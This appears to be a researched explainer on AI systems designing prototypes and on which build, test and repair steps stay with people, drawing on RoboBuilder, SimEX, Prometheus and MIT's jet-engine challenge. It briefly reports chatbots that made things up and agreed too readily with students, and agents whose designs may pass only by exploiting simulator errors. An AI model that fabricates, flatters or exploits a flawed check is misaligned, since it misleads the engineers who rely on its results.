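# Could an AI engineer build and test prototypes through robots, and which physical steps would stay with people?

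## The build-and-test loop and the idea of an AI engineer

A prototype is a trial version of a product that engineers build to find out whether a design works before making it in quantity. Most physical products go through several prototypes. In the build-and-test loop, an engineer designs a prototype, a workshop makes and assembles the parts, someone tests the result, and the engineer judges it and revises the design. Some companies now want to hand the engineer's work to an AI engineer, an AI system that does engineering across many kinds of product.

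An AI engineer that only designs still needs people to build and test its prototypes. Robots could in principle do this work instead, but it involves many different jobs, and a robot that does one well may be useless at another.

### The physical steps, in one small example

One example of a prototype is a 3D-printed plastic bracket holding a small electric motor meant to drive a cart's wheel. The motor is a metal cylinder 25 millimeters across. The bracket has a round pocket for the motor, a hole in the pocket's floor for the shaft, and two screw holes. The designer draws the pocket 25.3 millimeters wide, which leaves a 0.3-millimeter clearance (the gap between two parts that fit together).

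| Physical step | What it involves here |
| --- | --- |
| Making parts | Print the bracket, pull it off the printer's bed, cut away the scaffolding that held up its overhangs |
| Fetching and loading | Find the motor, screws and wire; refill the printer; put each part where a hand or gripper can reach it |
| Assembly | Push the motor into the pocket and turn it until the screw holes line up |
| Wiring and fastening | Drive two small screws without stripping the threads; solder two wires to the motor; keep them clear of the shaft |
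| Setting up the test | Bolt the bracket to a bench, couple the shaft to a brake that acts as the load, connect power and a temperature sensor |
| Running the test | Switch on, raise the load in stages, record speed, current and temperature |
| Judging fit and result | Decide whether the motor sits straight and firm, and whether the readings meet the requirement |
| Resetting | Let the motor cool, release the brake, put everything back to its starting state for another trial |
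| Repair | Swap a burnt-out motor, extract a stripped screw, clear a jammed printer |

The printer runs by itself, and a computer wired to the power supply can run the whole test unattended. Most of the manual work is in the steps around printing and testing. It is easy to leave out of a plan because technicians don't think of it as separate work. For example, a technician pushing the motor into the pocket notices that it is tight, pulls it out, sees a ridge of plastic, scrapes it off and tries again. This takes ten seconds and includes assembly, judgment and repair, and a robot needs a working method for each.

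Judging a test also involves working out why the prototype failed. If the motor tilts after five minutes under load, the pocket may be too loose, the screws may have worked free, or the motor may have warmed the bracket to around 60 °C, where the most common printing plastic softens. Each cause calls for a different revision, so an AI engineer told only that the prototype failed has little basis for choosing one.

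### Why prototypes are harder for robots than mass production

Robots have worked on production lines for decades, and much of their success comes from how carefully engineers arrange the surroundings. A good industrial arm returns to a stored position within a few hundredths of a millimeter. If every bracket arrives in exactly the same place, the arm can fit motors without machine vision. Engineers usually position the brackets with a fixture, a holder that keeps a part in a known position.

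The fixture matters because the motor has only 0.3 millimeters of clearance, so it can be off-center by at most 0.15 millimeters and still go in. A bracket lying loose on a bench may be centimeters from where the program expects it, and a motor can easily be a millimeter out of place between the gripper's fingers. The arm's precision doesn't correct either error.

But someone has to design, make and adjust a fixture. Suppose a technician can assemble the bracket by hand in ten minutes, while building a fixture and programming the arm takes forty hours. The automation saves labor only after 240 brackets. A prototype shop may want three, and the second may have a different shape from the first.

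Robots that learn from examples run into a similar problem. Their developers typically collect many recordings of the task, often by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. No such recordings exist for a newly designed bracket. Skills learned on other parts may carry over, and the robot's ability to handle the new bracket depends heavily on how well they do.

A first prototype also has no settled procedure, whereas on a production line a work sheet specifies the order of operations and how hard to tighten each screw. The technician building the prototype may learn only by getting it wrong that the wires have to be attached before the motor goes into its pocket, because the pocket's wall covers the terminals once the motor is in.

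Checking the work is also a problem. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that software tests usually come with the code, and that a program can easily run them after every edit. For a physical task, someone first has to arrange a way to judge the result. The judge might be a person, a model that looks at photographs, or a program that reads an instrument. Engineers call an automatic judge a success detector, and it can be wrong. Each check also takes robot time and may wear out a motor.

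A simulator can replace some physical trials, but a design or a robot's behavior can turn out differently in reality than in simulation, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. For example, a pocket that is perfectly round and 25.3 millimeters wide in simulation may be slightly oval when printed, with a seam down one side where the printer started each layer.

Prototyping is easier for robots than mass production in some ways. Speed hardly matters, and a failed attempt wastes an hour rather than stopping a production line. The AI that designs the bracket could also design a printable fixture for it, or add a sloped rim that guides the motor into the pocket. So the comparison with mass production doesn't rule out robots, but it does mean that a robot's record on a production line is weak evidence of what it could do in a prototype shop.

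### Prometheus and the "artificial general engineer"

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, leads the company Prometheus with Vik Bajaj, a former executive at Google's research arm X. In June 2026 the company announced that it had raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation. Its founders call their goal an "artificial general engineer", which Quartz (2026) described as a system that could take a complex product such as a jet engine from concept through production.

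Prometheus wants to give engineers tools that make the "dream-build loop" at least ten times faster. In an interview for Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*, Bezos gave the example of asking a manufacturer for an existing jet engine with 10% more thrust, which could take ten years. In Hoffman's (2026) *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, he described turning a job for 100 engineers over ten years into one for ten engineers over one year. That would cut calendar time tenfold and labor a hundredfold, from 1,000 engineer-years to 10.

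Prometheus targets the work that comes before production, including prototyping. According to Axios, the company isn't about robotics or automating factories, though Bezos acknowledges that customers could use its tools to design and manufacture both.

The most specific claims so far come from Silicon Valley & The World, a two-day conference that the news organization Semafor (2026) held in November 2026. Bezos and Bajaj appeared there on November 17. Tiarsmith (2026) reported in *Such A Funny Idea* that Bezos said Prometheus's tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours, work that would take a team of 10 to 20 people months. The Chinese technology writer 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, gave the usual time as six to nine months and included valves among the products. 宇航猿 also wrote that Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, is privately trying the tools on two projects,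 and that Bezos denied on stage that Prometheus is building two-legged robots.

Bezos was comparing design times. A foundry still has to make the chip, which typically takes weeks or months, and somebody still has to assemble the radio, power it up and measure it. The overall speedup depends on how much of a project's time goes to design. Suppose a radio takes six months to design and two months to make, assemble and test. Cutting the design work to 12 hours reduces the total from eight months to slightly over two, which makes the loop about four times faster. To be ten times faster, the whole loop would have to take about 24 days.

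Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If one part of a job takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. In the radio example *p* is 0.75, and no value of *s*, however large, brings the result above 4. To reach ten, everything other than design must fit into a tenth of the original time.

A better design tool could reduce the number of prototypes a project needs, and with it the handwork of building them. Prometheus seems to be counting on something like this. 宇航猿 describes neural networks that replace slow physics simulations, combined with a model that handles heat, mechanics and electromagnetism together. In traditional engineering, setting up one such simulation can take days or weeks. In an internal trial, an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system to design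 one in a single prompt. It compared several layouts and chose two rotors stacked on one axis, much like the real aircraft. RoboBuilder, a test in which AI agents design small robots and people build them, measures a similar ability on a much smaller scale.

Simulation won't remove the need to build things, and the founders' remarks suggest that a lack of data is the reason. They told Axios that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to train on, and told Hoffman that they create most of their data themselves, drawing on the laws of physics and on test results from manufacturers they wouldn't name. Much of what a workshop learns never gets written down. At the November event, Bezos talked about precision casting. As 宇航猿 retells it, experienced workers still look for cracks in X-ray images, add insulation to the mold where they think it will help, and pour again. In this build-and-test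 loop, people do the judging and the repair by eye and from memory.

Prometheus may be preparing for some physical work of its own. 宇航猿 reports that in August 2026 it leased about 9,300 square meters of industrial space in West Oakland, California, and chose the site for its heavy-duty electricity supply. That power supply suggests Prometheus plans to run machinery there, though not necessarily robots.

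### How a robot is controlled

A robot arm is a chain of motorized joints with a tool, called the end effector, at the tip. The end effector is often a two-finger gripper and sometimes a five-finger hand. A policy turns what the robot senses into movements, and it can be a program or a trained neural network.

The traditional kind, still common in factories, is a fixed program. A technician moves the arm to each position it will need and stores the positions, and the arm replays the sequence. To place the motor, the arm might go to the tray, close the gripper, go to a point above the pocket, descend 20 millimeters, and open the gripper. If the bracket has shifted by a centimeter, the arm still makes the same movements and rams the motor into the bracket's edge.

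Language models allowed a more flexible approach, in which the model decides what the robot should do next. Li and colleagues describe a range of such systems, which vary in how much freedom the model has. SayCan, from 2022, chose from a fixed set of trained skills. A language model scored how well each skill's description suited the request, a second model estimated whether the skill could succeed from the current situation, and the robot carried out the skill with the best combined score. For example, "pick up the screwdriver" might suit the request perfectly but not be chosen because no screwdriver was within reach.

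Code as Policies, from 2023, let the language model write a whole program. The program calls ready-made functions for perception (find the pocket in the camera image), planning (choose a grasp) and control (move there, close the gripper). It can also contain its own arithmetic and feedback loops. A coding agent is a language model that goes further by running the programs it writes, reading the results and trying again.

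Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a robot that has to put a moka pot on a stove. When the gripper misses the pot, the agent examines images from just before and after the grasp, rereads its code, and finds that it aimed at the center of the pot's outline. It changes the target to the handle, runs the program again from fifty starting positions, and saves the fix for other tasks. Because the program is still available after the attempt, the agent can find the faulty line, change it and compare the two versions. But a program that lifts the pot may still fail to place it upright on the burner, and the agent can only correct failures that it or its success detector detects.

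A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, without a program in between. Developers train it largely on recorded demonstrations. It suits movements that are hard to specify in code, such as threading a floppy wire past a shaft. But when it makes a mistake, there is no line of code to correct, so the usual remedy is more training.

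Developers also mix these approaches. In a system called Harness VLA, a language model plans the task and calls ordinary functions for some steps and a VLA for others. For the bracket, a program might handle the move to the bench and leave the wire to the VLA.

### What a robot can sense

All of these policies depend on sensor data. The gripper's position is the easiest information to obtain. Sensors in the joints measure their angles, and the controller uses these angles to calculate where the gripper is. The joint sensors don't measure where the bracket is.

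Cameras can show where the parts are, and some also measure depth. But the gripper and the motor tend to block the view of the pocket just as the motor is about to enter it. Shiny metal and plain black plastic are also hard to locate precisely.

A force sensor, usually at the wrist, measures how hard the tool is pushing and twisting in each direction. Some arms estimate this from the current in their joint motors. Touch sensors on the fingertips detect where contact occurs and, in some designs, whether the part is slipping, though they still provide far less information than human skin does.

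Fitting the motor takes several of these together. Using images, the arm might bring the motor to within a millimeter of the pocket's center, but it has to be within 0.15 millimeters. So the arm lowers the motor until the wrist sensor registers contact, then slides it in a small widening spiral while pressing lightly. When the resistance suddenly drops, the motor has probably entered the pocket. If the resistance climbs again a few millimeters down, the motor may have tilted and jammed, or it may have hit a blob of plastic left by the printer. The force reading can look much the same in both cases. To tell which it was, a technician would pull the motor out and run a finger around the inside of the pocket.

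## RoboBuilder: AI agents design small robots and people build them

In *RoboBuilder* (2026), by Nehme, Nam and colleagues at MIT, four coding agents designed small motorized robots and revised some of those that failed. The researchers built all 135 robots by hand, ran them and judged the results, which took an estimated 240 hours. No robot did any of the building, so the study doesn't show whether one could. But it does give a good idea of how much physical work an AI engineer creates, and of how often a design that works in simulation still works once built.

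### The design task

Each robot had to cross one of ten obstacles: a ramp, a gap, a narrow bridge, a cord, steps, bumps, a seesaw, a gap with a drop on the far side, a wall or a U-turn. Each obstacle had three levels of difficulty. The higher levels allowed less time and made the obstacle harder to cross, for example with a steeper ramp or a narrower bridge. The four agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent attempted all 30 tasks, for 120 attempts in total.

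The agents chose from a box of 3,057 stock parts of 132 types, much like those in construction toys: bricks, beams, pins, axles, gears, wheels, chains, motors and battery boxes. A finished design was a file listing every part with its position and connections, plus a motor program of up to 200 timed commands. A program might run one motor at full speed for two seconds and then brake. The robots had no sensors, so one that landed crooked after a bump could not correct its direction. The task therefore leaves out a large part of engineering, since many machines use sensors and feedback to make up for small errors in their assembly.

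Software first checked that a design could physically exist, for instance that no two unconnected parts overlapped by more than 0.3 millimeters. The agent then tested the design in a physics simulator and revised it based on the results, using up to 30 simulations. If nothing passed, the agent got 30 more simulations and could add up to four copies of one 3D-printed part it had designed. To pass, the robot had to reach the goal and stay there upright and intact for five seconds. It had to do this in a normal run, in a run that started 1 millimeter off-center, and in a run with the commands delayed by 50 milliseconds.

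The agents needed this trial and error. When the researchers asked each model for a design in one go, without the simulator, no model passed more than two of the 30 tasks. With the simulator, the agents passed between 53% and 80% of the tasks.

The stock parts made building much easier than it is for most prototypes. They snap together on an 8-millimeter grid, so nobody had to cut, solder, glue or screw them, and a part that fits at all is usually in the right place. Fitting a motor into a printed bracket with 0.3 millimeters of clearance is harder. Making the robots' printed parts was closer to ordinary prototyping. The researchers printed a test piece to find hole sizes that fit the stock pins and axles, and chose 5.0 millimeters for the pin holes.

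### Why the first robots failed

Nehme and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the probability that a design fails in reality given that it passed in simulation:

gap = P(fails on the real course | passes in the simulator)

If 100 designs pass in the simulator and 66 of them cross the real course, the gap is 34%. The definition doesn't count designs that the simulator rejects but that would have worked. The researchers built almost none of the designs that failed in simulation, so they can't say how common this error is.

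The first version of the simulator used the parts' shapes and masses, and relied on public data and estimates for friction, joint strength and motor power. Fifteen designs passed in simulation. The researchers built all 15, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. The measured gap, meaning the share of passing designs that failed on the real course, was 100%, though with only 15 designs the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 82%.

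Many of these failures came from things the simulator left out. On a steep ramp, a battery box came off its studs. In another robot, the motor whined while its gears slipped, and the wheels never turned. The simulator had treated such joints as stronger than they were.

One of the agents, Opus 5.5, then had to correct the simulator. It asked the researchers for measurements, which they took using the toy parts.

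| What the agent wanted to know | What people did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How firmly a friction pin holds a joint | Hung beams on a pinned joint | About 4.5 N mm; the simulator had assumed 24.5 |
| How hard studs grip | Hung bricks from a motor attached by four studs until it came off | 515 grams, or 1.26 newtons per stud |
| How slippery the course is | Tilted the board until a brick slid | 23 degrees, a friction coefficient of 0.42 |
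| How much power a car needs to start | Tried the motor's speed levels | Level 1 on the flat, level 3 on a 32-degree slope |

The largest error was in the friction pin's assumed resistance to turning, which is measured in newton-millimeters (N mm). One N mm is the twisting effect of a one-newton force acting one millimeter from the pivot. Suppose one friction pin holds a light, 10-centimeter robot arm at an angle. With the assumed value, the arm could hold about 25 grams at its tip, but in reality it could hold less than 5 grams. More simulations wouldn't have revealed the error, because they would all have used the same wrong number.

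These tests need no special equipment, and each probably took a person a few minutes. But each uses a different improvised setup that may never be needed again, which makes the tests as awkward for a robot as building a first prototype.

Opus 5.5 also used videos of real runs to correct the simulator over five rounds. It adjusted parameters to match the videos and added missing physics one effect at a time, such as studs peeling apart, chains skipping teeth, and battery voltage sagging under load. The researchers built 26 robots for this work. The corrected simulator reproduced the outcomes of 35 of 38 filmed runs, including nine of the ten that the team had set aside for validation. Those ten also influenced which changes the agent kept, so they somewhat overstate the simulator's accuracy, and new designs were a harder test.

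### Two thirds of simulated passes held

The agents restarted the full set of tasks with the corrected simulator. This time 86 of the 120 attempts produced a passing design, and 57 of those robots crossed the real course.

| Level | Passed in simulation | Crossed for real | Share of passes that held | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39 of 40 | 30 | 77% | 23% |
| 2 | 28 of 40 | 19 | 68% | 32% |
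| 3 | 19 of 40 | 8 | 42% | 58% |
| All | 86 of 120 | 57 | 66% | 34% |

The improvement from 0 of 15 is large, though the two figures come from different designs. The share of all attempts that ended in a working prototype matters more to someone who wants one. That share was 75% at level 1, just under half at level 2, and 20% at level 3. The 42% at level 3 is based on only 19 built robots, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 64%.

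The harder levels probably have a larger gap partly because they leave less room for error. The agents' way of working may add to it. An agent keeps changing its design until one passes, so it can end up with a design that passes only because of a mistake in the simulator. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that program robot arms, warns about the same problem. The more attempts an agent needs, the more chances it has to hit such a mistake. In RoboBuilder's task-by-task results, the median passing design came on the 10th simulation at level 1 and the 22nd at level 3.

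People caused some of the failures too. Robots stalled at a step or a wall, fell off, tipped over or ended up hanging under the cord. Nehme and colleagues trace these failures to causes including a lopsided build, a drivetrain the builder had put together too tightly, parts that worked loose, and small differences between the real course and the simulated one. A simulation of the design as drawn can't predict a builder's mistake. The team built each design only once, so the results don't show how many of the 29 failures a second, more careful build would have prevented.

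The agents did much worse when one robot had to meet several requirements at once, as most products must. In an extra task, each agent designed a single robot with a 3D-printed structure to cross all ten level-1 obstacles. The obstacles impose conflicting requirements, since the bumps call for ground clearance, the bridge for left and right wheels set close together, and the cord for a light body that can hang. The best of these robots crossed six of the ten obstacles, both in simulation and in reality, although every agent could cross at least nine with separate robots. Two of the four robots crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation, which shows that the simulator sometimes rejects designs that work.

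RoboBuilder's estimate of the gap is useful because it is based on 86 built designs. *Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to design flexible robots that bend when motors pull on internal tendons. In simulation, 96.2% of the designs passed a basic feasibility check, but only 26.7% could do their task after training. The team built only three of the robots, and all three worked. That is encouraging, but even if the three were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

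### Redesigning from videos of failures

Eighteen robots that had passed in simulation at levels 1 and 2 failed on the real course. The researchers sent each failure back to the agent that had designed the robot, along with videos of every try and tools for comparing them with the simulation.

Before running anything, the agent had to write a failure record. It had to list at least five timestamped events for each try, describe what every motor did, and note at least three differences between the video and the simulation. It also had to name the part that failed and decide whether the cause was the design, the simulator, or the people who built and ran the robot. Technicians make this kind of diagnosis after a failed test, and the agent made it entirely from video.

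The agent could then correct its own copy of the simulator by changing at most two parameters and adding at most one. An automatic check accepted the correction only if the old design now failed in simulation as it had in reality. For example, Opus 5.5 saw a robot's spoked wheels spinning against the ridge of a bump and lowered the friction between hard plastic and the printed rods from 0.387 to 0.30.

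The next step was the redesign, which had to pass the usual test and at least three of five extra simulations. These randomly varied motor strength, starting position and any values the agent was unsure of, to guard against a design that works only when every number is exactly right.

Agents found an acceptable redesign for 17 of the 18 failures. The researchers built all 17, and 13 crossed. The share of level-1 and level-2 designs that worked for real rose from 73% to 93%, so the gap fell from 27% to 7%. When a robot had got partway across before failing, the agent usually replaced the whole mechanism, and every one of those replacements worked. When it had barely started, the agent usually kept the machine and adjusted it, which worked in five of seven cases. (The counts by type of redesign include one extra robot that the researchers left out of the pass rates.)

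It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the agents' diagnosis. Each redesign was also a fresh build, and nobody rebuilt the failed designs unchanged for comparison. If a sticky axle had caused a failure, another robot of the same design might have crossed. The researchers also didn't separate the effect of correcting the simulator from the effect of seeing what went wrong. And because the agents retried the same obstacle, the 93% measures how well they recover from a known failure and doesn't predict how well their next new design would do.

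SimEX used a similar method on existing robot arms. After each real trial, a coding agent replayed its program in simulation, adjusted the simulator until it reproduced what had happened, and tested several fixes in simulation before using the real arm again. With ten minutes of robot time per task, Hu and colleagues' system succeeded in 26 of 30 trials on jobs such as folding a towel and scanning a barcode, compared with 3 for the best alternative. The arm stays the same between trials, so each correction remains useful and a new attempt requires only a new program. In RoboBuilder, a new attempt usually required a new machine, which took a person about two hours to build and test.

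### What people did, and how long it took

The agents designed the robots, wrote their motor programs and worked out why they had failed. People did nearly everything else.

| Step | Who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Making parts | A 3D printer ran for about 106 hours; the stock parts came ready-made |
| Checking the design before building | Researchers, after the automatic checks |
| Assembly and wiring | Researchers, about 13,000 pieces |
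| Bench measurements | Researchers, at the agent's request |
| Setting up and filming tests | Researchers |
| Running the test | The robot, following its timed commands |
| Judging whether it crossed | Researchers, from the videos |
| Diagnosing a failure | Agents, from the videos |
| Resetting the course and repairing robots | Researchers |

Of these, judging looks the easiest to automate, because a camera can detect whether a robot has reached the goal, but the researchers judged every real-world result themselves.

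The 240 hours are an estimate based on two measurements, both made on a single robot with 125 pieces. Assembly took 43 seconds per piece. Repairing the robot between tries, resetting the course and filming took another 30 minutes for each course that a robot ran on. The median passing design has 114 pieces, so building it takes

114 × 43 seconds = 4,902 seconds, or about 82 minutes.

With the half hour of testing and repair, that makes just under two hours per robot. Applying both rates to every stage of the study shows where the time went:

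| Stage | Robots | Assembly (hours) | Repairs, resets and filming (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting the simulator | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| Main set of designs | 87 | 112 | 44 |
| Robots for all ten obstacles | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Redesigns after failures | 18 | 26 | 9 |
| Total | 135 | 154 | 86 |

Assembly accounts for about 64% of the physical work time. A robot that assembled everything instantly but left the remaining work to people would make the physical work only 2.8 times faster. The speedup would be much smaller for the four robots designed for all ten obstacles, because each needed about 40 minutes to assemble its stock parts and five hours on the courses.

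These figures depend heavily on that one 125-piece robot. If the average piece took 30 seconds, the total would drop to about 193 hours. But the formula doesn't include building the courses, making the bench measurements or watching the videos, so the researchers' full workload was larger.

Building and testing would have taken far longer without the simulator. The agents ran 3,538 simulations on the crossing tasks to arrive at 86 designs worth building. Building and testing each one took nearly two hours, so doing the same for every simulation would have taken about 6,600 hours. Since over a third of the changes affected only the motor program and many others replaced just a few parts, the real number would be lower, but still in the thousands.

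Nehme and colleagues name a robot that builds and tests designs, which agents could call on as a tool, as future work.

### Designs that are hard to assemble

None of the tasks rewarded the agents for making their robots easy to build. The median passing design has 2.6 times as many pieces as the passing design with the fewest pieces for the same task. A quarter of all pieces are pins, bushes and connectors that only hold other parts together.

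Engineers have a long-established method for finding such waste, called design for assembly. Its usual advice is to use fewer parts, insert them from above, and avoid turning the product over during assembly. The method also counts the parts that a product really needs as separate pieces, for instance because they have to move relative to each other. Nehme and colleagues adapted it into a score:

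efficiency = (3 seconds × number of necessary parts) / estimated assembly time

A product made only of necessary parts, each taking three seconds to fit, would score 100%. The median RoboBuilder design scores 16%, and only 22% of its parts are necessary.

The score's time estimates are far too low for this kind of work. A design with 114 pieces, 25 of them necessary, would score 16% if its estimated assembly time were about eight minutes. At the measured rate, assembly would take 82 minutes. Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates fall short of real builds and report only the efficiency. The estimates may be low partly because such methods grew out of production, where workers have the parts laid out and already know the sequence. Someone building a prototype has to find each piece in the box and work out where it goes.

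The analysis also found 20 blocked insertions in the median design, where a part placed earlier is in the way of the next one. For example, an axle might have to slide into a hole from the left when a beam already covers that side. A person might bend the beam slightly, or take it off and put it back later. The score adds three seconds for each blocked insertion, a figure the researchers chose and haven't checked against real builds. But a robot arm that can only push the axle straight in could fail to complete the assembly.

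Robots with fewer pieces also worked more often. In a random pair of one robot that crossed and one that failed, the one that crossed has fewer pieces about two times out of three. The efficiency score predicts success about equally well, but adds little once piece count is known. Extra pieces could plausibly cause failures, since each added joint can come loose or be assembled wrongly. But harder obstacles may also require bigger robots, so the correlation doesn't prove that extra pieces are the cause.

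Some evidence suggests that agents could do better if asked. In a follow-up task, the researchers told them to make their passing designs as light as possible. The agents cut the mass to between 52% and 70% of the original, mostly by removing structure that the obstacle didn't require. For the easiest bridge, all four designed similar compact cars weighing 166 to 176 grams. A lighter robot isn't necessarily easier to assemble, but the result suggests that the agents had included much of the original structure because nothing discouraged it.

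*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a wider range of objects. It had 30 AI systems design things such as wheelchairs, furniture and laboratory instruments, and scored the designs without building any. The leading models scored around 59 to 69 out of 100 for a workable assembly sequence, but only about 20 for whether the object would operate in simulation. When the prompt specified what the object's parts had to do, the operation score rose by 12 points on average across models. Letting the models inspect and revise their work over three rounds raised overall scores by only about 2%. The instructions therefore probably need to require easy assembly too, since the agents are unlikely to add that requirement themselves.

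To act on that requirement, an agent would need a way to check it before anyone starts building. *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge, 2026) presents a tool that could help. It takes the 3D shapes of a product's parts and finds an assembly order by taking the product apart in a physics simulator. It then writes an illustrated manual for a person or, if no order works, a report listing the parts at fault and a suggested change. On 136 products with 5 to 30 parts, its sequences cut estimated assembly time by 35% compared with a simpler planner that always removes the outermost part first. The estimate comes from a simulated robot arm, and nobody timed people following the instructions. Most of RoboBuilder's designs are also much larger than the products in this test.

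Changing the design can save more time than changing the order. Von Arx and colleagues cite the engineer Geoffrey Boothroyd's finding that design for assembly can cut assembly time by up to 85%, and note that engineers currently make such changes by hand over months. In *On-Demand Robotic Assembly via Differentiable Geometric Part Repair*, Schlafly, Schaub and colleagues (2026) automated some of this work for wooden objects that robot arms screw together. They trained a neural network to predict whether two blocks would fit the robots' tools, and used it to resize the blocks in AI-generated designs. The usual fix was to make a block thinner so that a 25-millimeter screw could reach through it into the next one. In simulated checks, 52 of 60 designs could then be screwed together, compared with 5 of 60 for an earlier method that moved the blocks without resizing them. Only 22 of the 60 met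 every constraint of the robots' workspace, including a collision-free path for each movement. Thinner blocks also made some objects, such as a penguin and a tower, less recognizable than in the AI's original designs.

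## People building hardware with AI help: a student jet engine and prototype technicians

RoboBuilder mostly used ready-made parts that snap together. In early 2026, MIT undergraduates did work closer to ordinary engineering when they designed small jet engines with AI help and had to get the parts made before assembling them. They were competing in the JARVIS Challenge, which MIT's aerospace department ran to find out whether AI can speed up the cycle of building and testing.

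### Four weeks and nearly unlimited AI

A jet engine compresses air and burns fuel with it in a chamber called the combustor. The hot gas spins a turbine on its way out, and the turbine drives the compressor through a shaft. According to *Can AI build a jet engine?*, the MIT AeroAstro department's own account of the challenge, each team had to build an engine with one such shaft and 50 to 100 pounds of thrust (about 220 to 445 newtons). The engine had to complete five 60-second runs on Jet-A, a standard airliner fuel.

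Thirty-one students formed seven teams, some all first-years and others mostly seniors. Many had never seen the inside of a gas turbine, the family of engines that includes jets. They could choose any design, material and manufacturing method, and could use MIT's machine shops, professional design software and outside suppliers. Sponsors helped pay for essentially unlimited use of AI through Parley, an MIT platform that offers models from several companies. The organizers could see every prompt and its cost.

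In the first week, students used the models mainly as tutors and assistants, to summarize textbooks, explain the design software, find references, build spreadsheets and compare design options. One team set up an AI agent as its project manager. By the end of the week, one of the seven teams had dropped out, and the other six had initial designs of varying quality.

Problems began in the second week, when the teams had to produce detailed drawings, order parts and build trial combustors. Claude and ChatGPT were still good at suggesting alternatives and filling gaps in knowledge. But they also made things up, agreed too readily with the students and showed little physical understanding, so the teams slowed down and lost trust in them. Elizabeth Tupaj, a member of the winning team, concluded that AI is good at finding and organizing information but "can't do design."

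That verdict applies to the models of early 2026 and to the way the students used them. MIT AeroAstro describes people asking models for advice but doesn't mention any model running the design software and revising a part based on the results. RoboBuilder's agents, by contrast, ran on newer models and could test their ideas in a simulator.

In the final weeks, the three remaining teams struggled with suppliers. AI searches turned up companies that had never dealt with the students and had no interest in their tight schedule. The suppliers that delivered were ones team members knew personally.

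Four weeks weren't enough for a whole engine, although MIT AeroAstro's *Special Course Listings* had advertised a one-month program in the January term in which teams would design, build and fire a working one. According to a photo caption in MIT News's (2026) version of the article, the four weeks' work was designing the engine and building and testing a smaller-scale combustor. Two teams went on to test full engines by the end of May.

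### Two engines on the test stand

| | Fast and Fractured | 811 Crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI | Heavy, especially for comparing engine layouts | Resisted it throughout |
| Experience | None with gas turbines | Some members had taken courses on gas turbine design; others were skilled at building things |
| Small combustor | Lit on the first attempt | Did not light on the first attempt |
| Full engine | The rotor rubbed against the housing and seized, ending the run early | Started, switched to Jet-A and produced net thrust |

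811 Crew won. MIT AeroAstro doesn't report the engine's thrust or whether it completed the five runs, so it isn't clear how much of the original target the team met.

Fast and Fractured had no background in gas turbines but was the only finalist whose combustor lit on the first try, which suggests that AI did not lead the team astray. Andreea Bobu, one of the professors in charge, said that the fastest team in the sprint had leaned heavily on AI, and that the winners' skepticism had slowed them down.

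The challenge also cannot show how much AI helped overall, because it had no control group and younger students used Parley more often, while performance correlated strongly with year in school. Suppose AI adds 10 points to any team's score and three more years of study add 40. A first-year team using AI would then finish 30 points behind a senior team working without it, and AI would look harmful even though it helped everyone who used it. Early luck also affected AI use. John Zhang, a teaching assistant, noticed that students who got no useful answers at the start tended to give up on the models for good.

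The organizers concluded that AI can greatly speed up this kind of engineering. They may be right, but the only engine reported to have produced thrust came from the team that relied on AI least. With only two full engines, one late delivery or badly seated bearing could have reversed that result. A fairer test would take many more than seven teams of similar experience and randomly assign them to work with or without AI.

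### Why the gap around a rotor depends on its builders

The rotor, the part of the engine that spins, has to fit closely inside a stationary housing. If the gap is too wide, gas leaks past the blades and the engine loses efficiency. If it is too narrow, the blades touch the housing. Lattime and Steinetz (2003), in *Turbine Engine Clearance Control Systems*, estimate that in large engines, 0.25 millimeters of extra clearance around the high-pressure turbine raises fuel consumption by about 1%.

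Builders can measure this clearance only when the engine is cold and still. As Bruni, Maleki and Krishnababu (2023) explain in *Deep learning modelling of manufacturing and build variations on multi-stage axial compressors*, manufacturers specify a target for the cold clearance and a tolerance around it, then measure the gap as they build the engine. The running clearance can be much smaller, because heat expands the rotor and spinning stretches it. At its narrowest point it is roughly

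running clearance = cold clearance − rotor growth + housing growth − off-center error

Suppose a small engine has a cold clearance of 0.30 millimeters between the rotor and the housing. When it runs, the rotor's radius grows by 0.40 millimeters and the housing's by 0.25, which leaves 0.15 millimeters all the way around. If the rotor also sits 0.15 millimeters off-center, it touches the housing on one side. The designer chooses the cold clearance and predicts how much each part will grow. The off-center error depends on how accurately someone machined the bearing seats and assembled the engine.

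The gap also changes during a run in ways that a static bench check can't reproduce. Lattime and Steinetz show measurements from the JT9D, a large airliner engine, during takeoff. The gap first shrank as the rotor sped up, then widened as the housing warmed, and closed again along the bottom as thrust and air loads bent the engine. At the tightest point, it was about 1.4 millimeters smaller than when the engine was idling on the ground.

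One of the professors, Zoltan Spakovszky, hinted at the importance of alignment during the weekly reviews without giving teams the answer. He might ask whether they knew what a rabbet fit was. A rabbet is a shallow step on one round part that fits into a matching recess on another and keeps the two centered. It works only if both surfaces are the right size and the person assembling the parts seats them squarely.

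Balance matters as well, since an unbalanced rotor vibrates and uses up some of the gap. Zhang, Whaples and colleagues, in *Design, Build, Ignite*, describe a smaller jet engine by another MIT student group, which balanced its rotor to a grade called G1.0. The grade means that the distance between the rotor's center of mass and its axis, multiplied by its speed in radians per second, is at most 1 millimeter per second. The engine was designed to run at 60,000 revolutions per minute, or about 6,283 radians per second, so the permitted distance is

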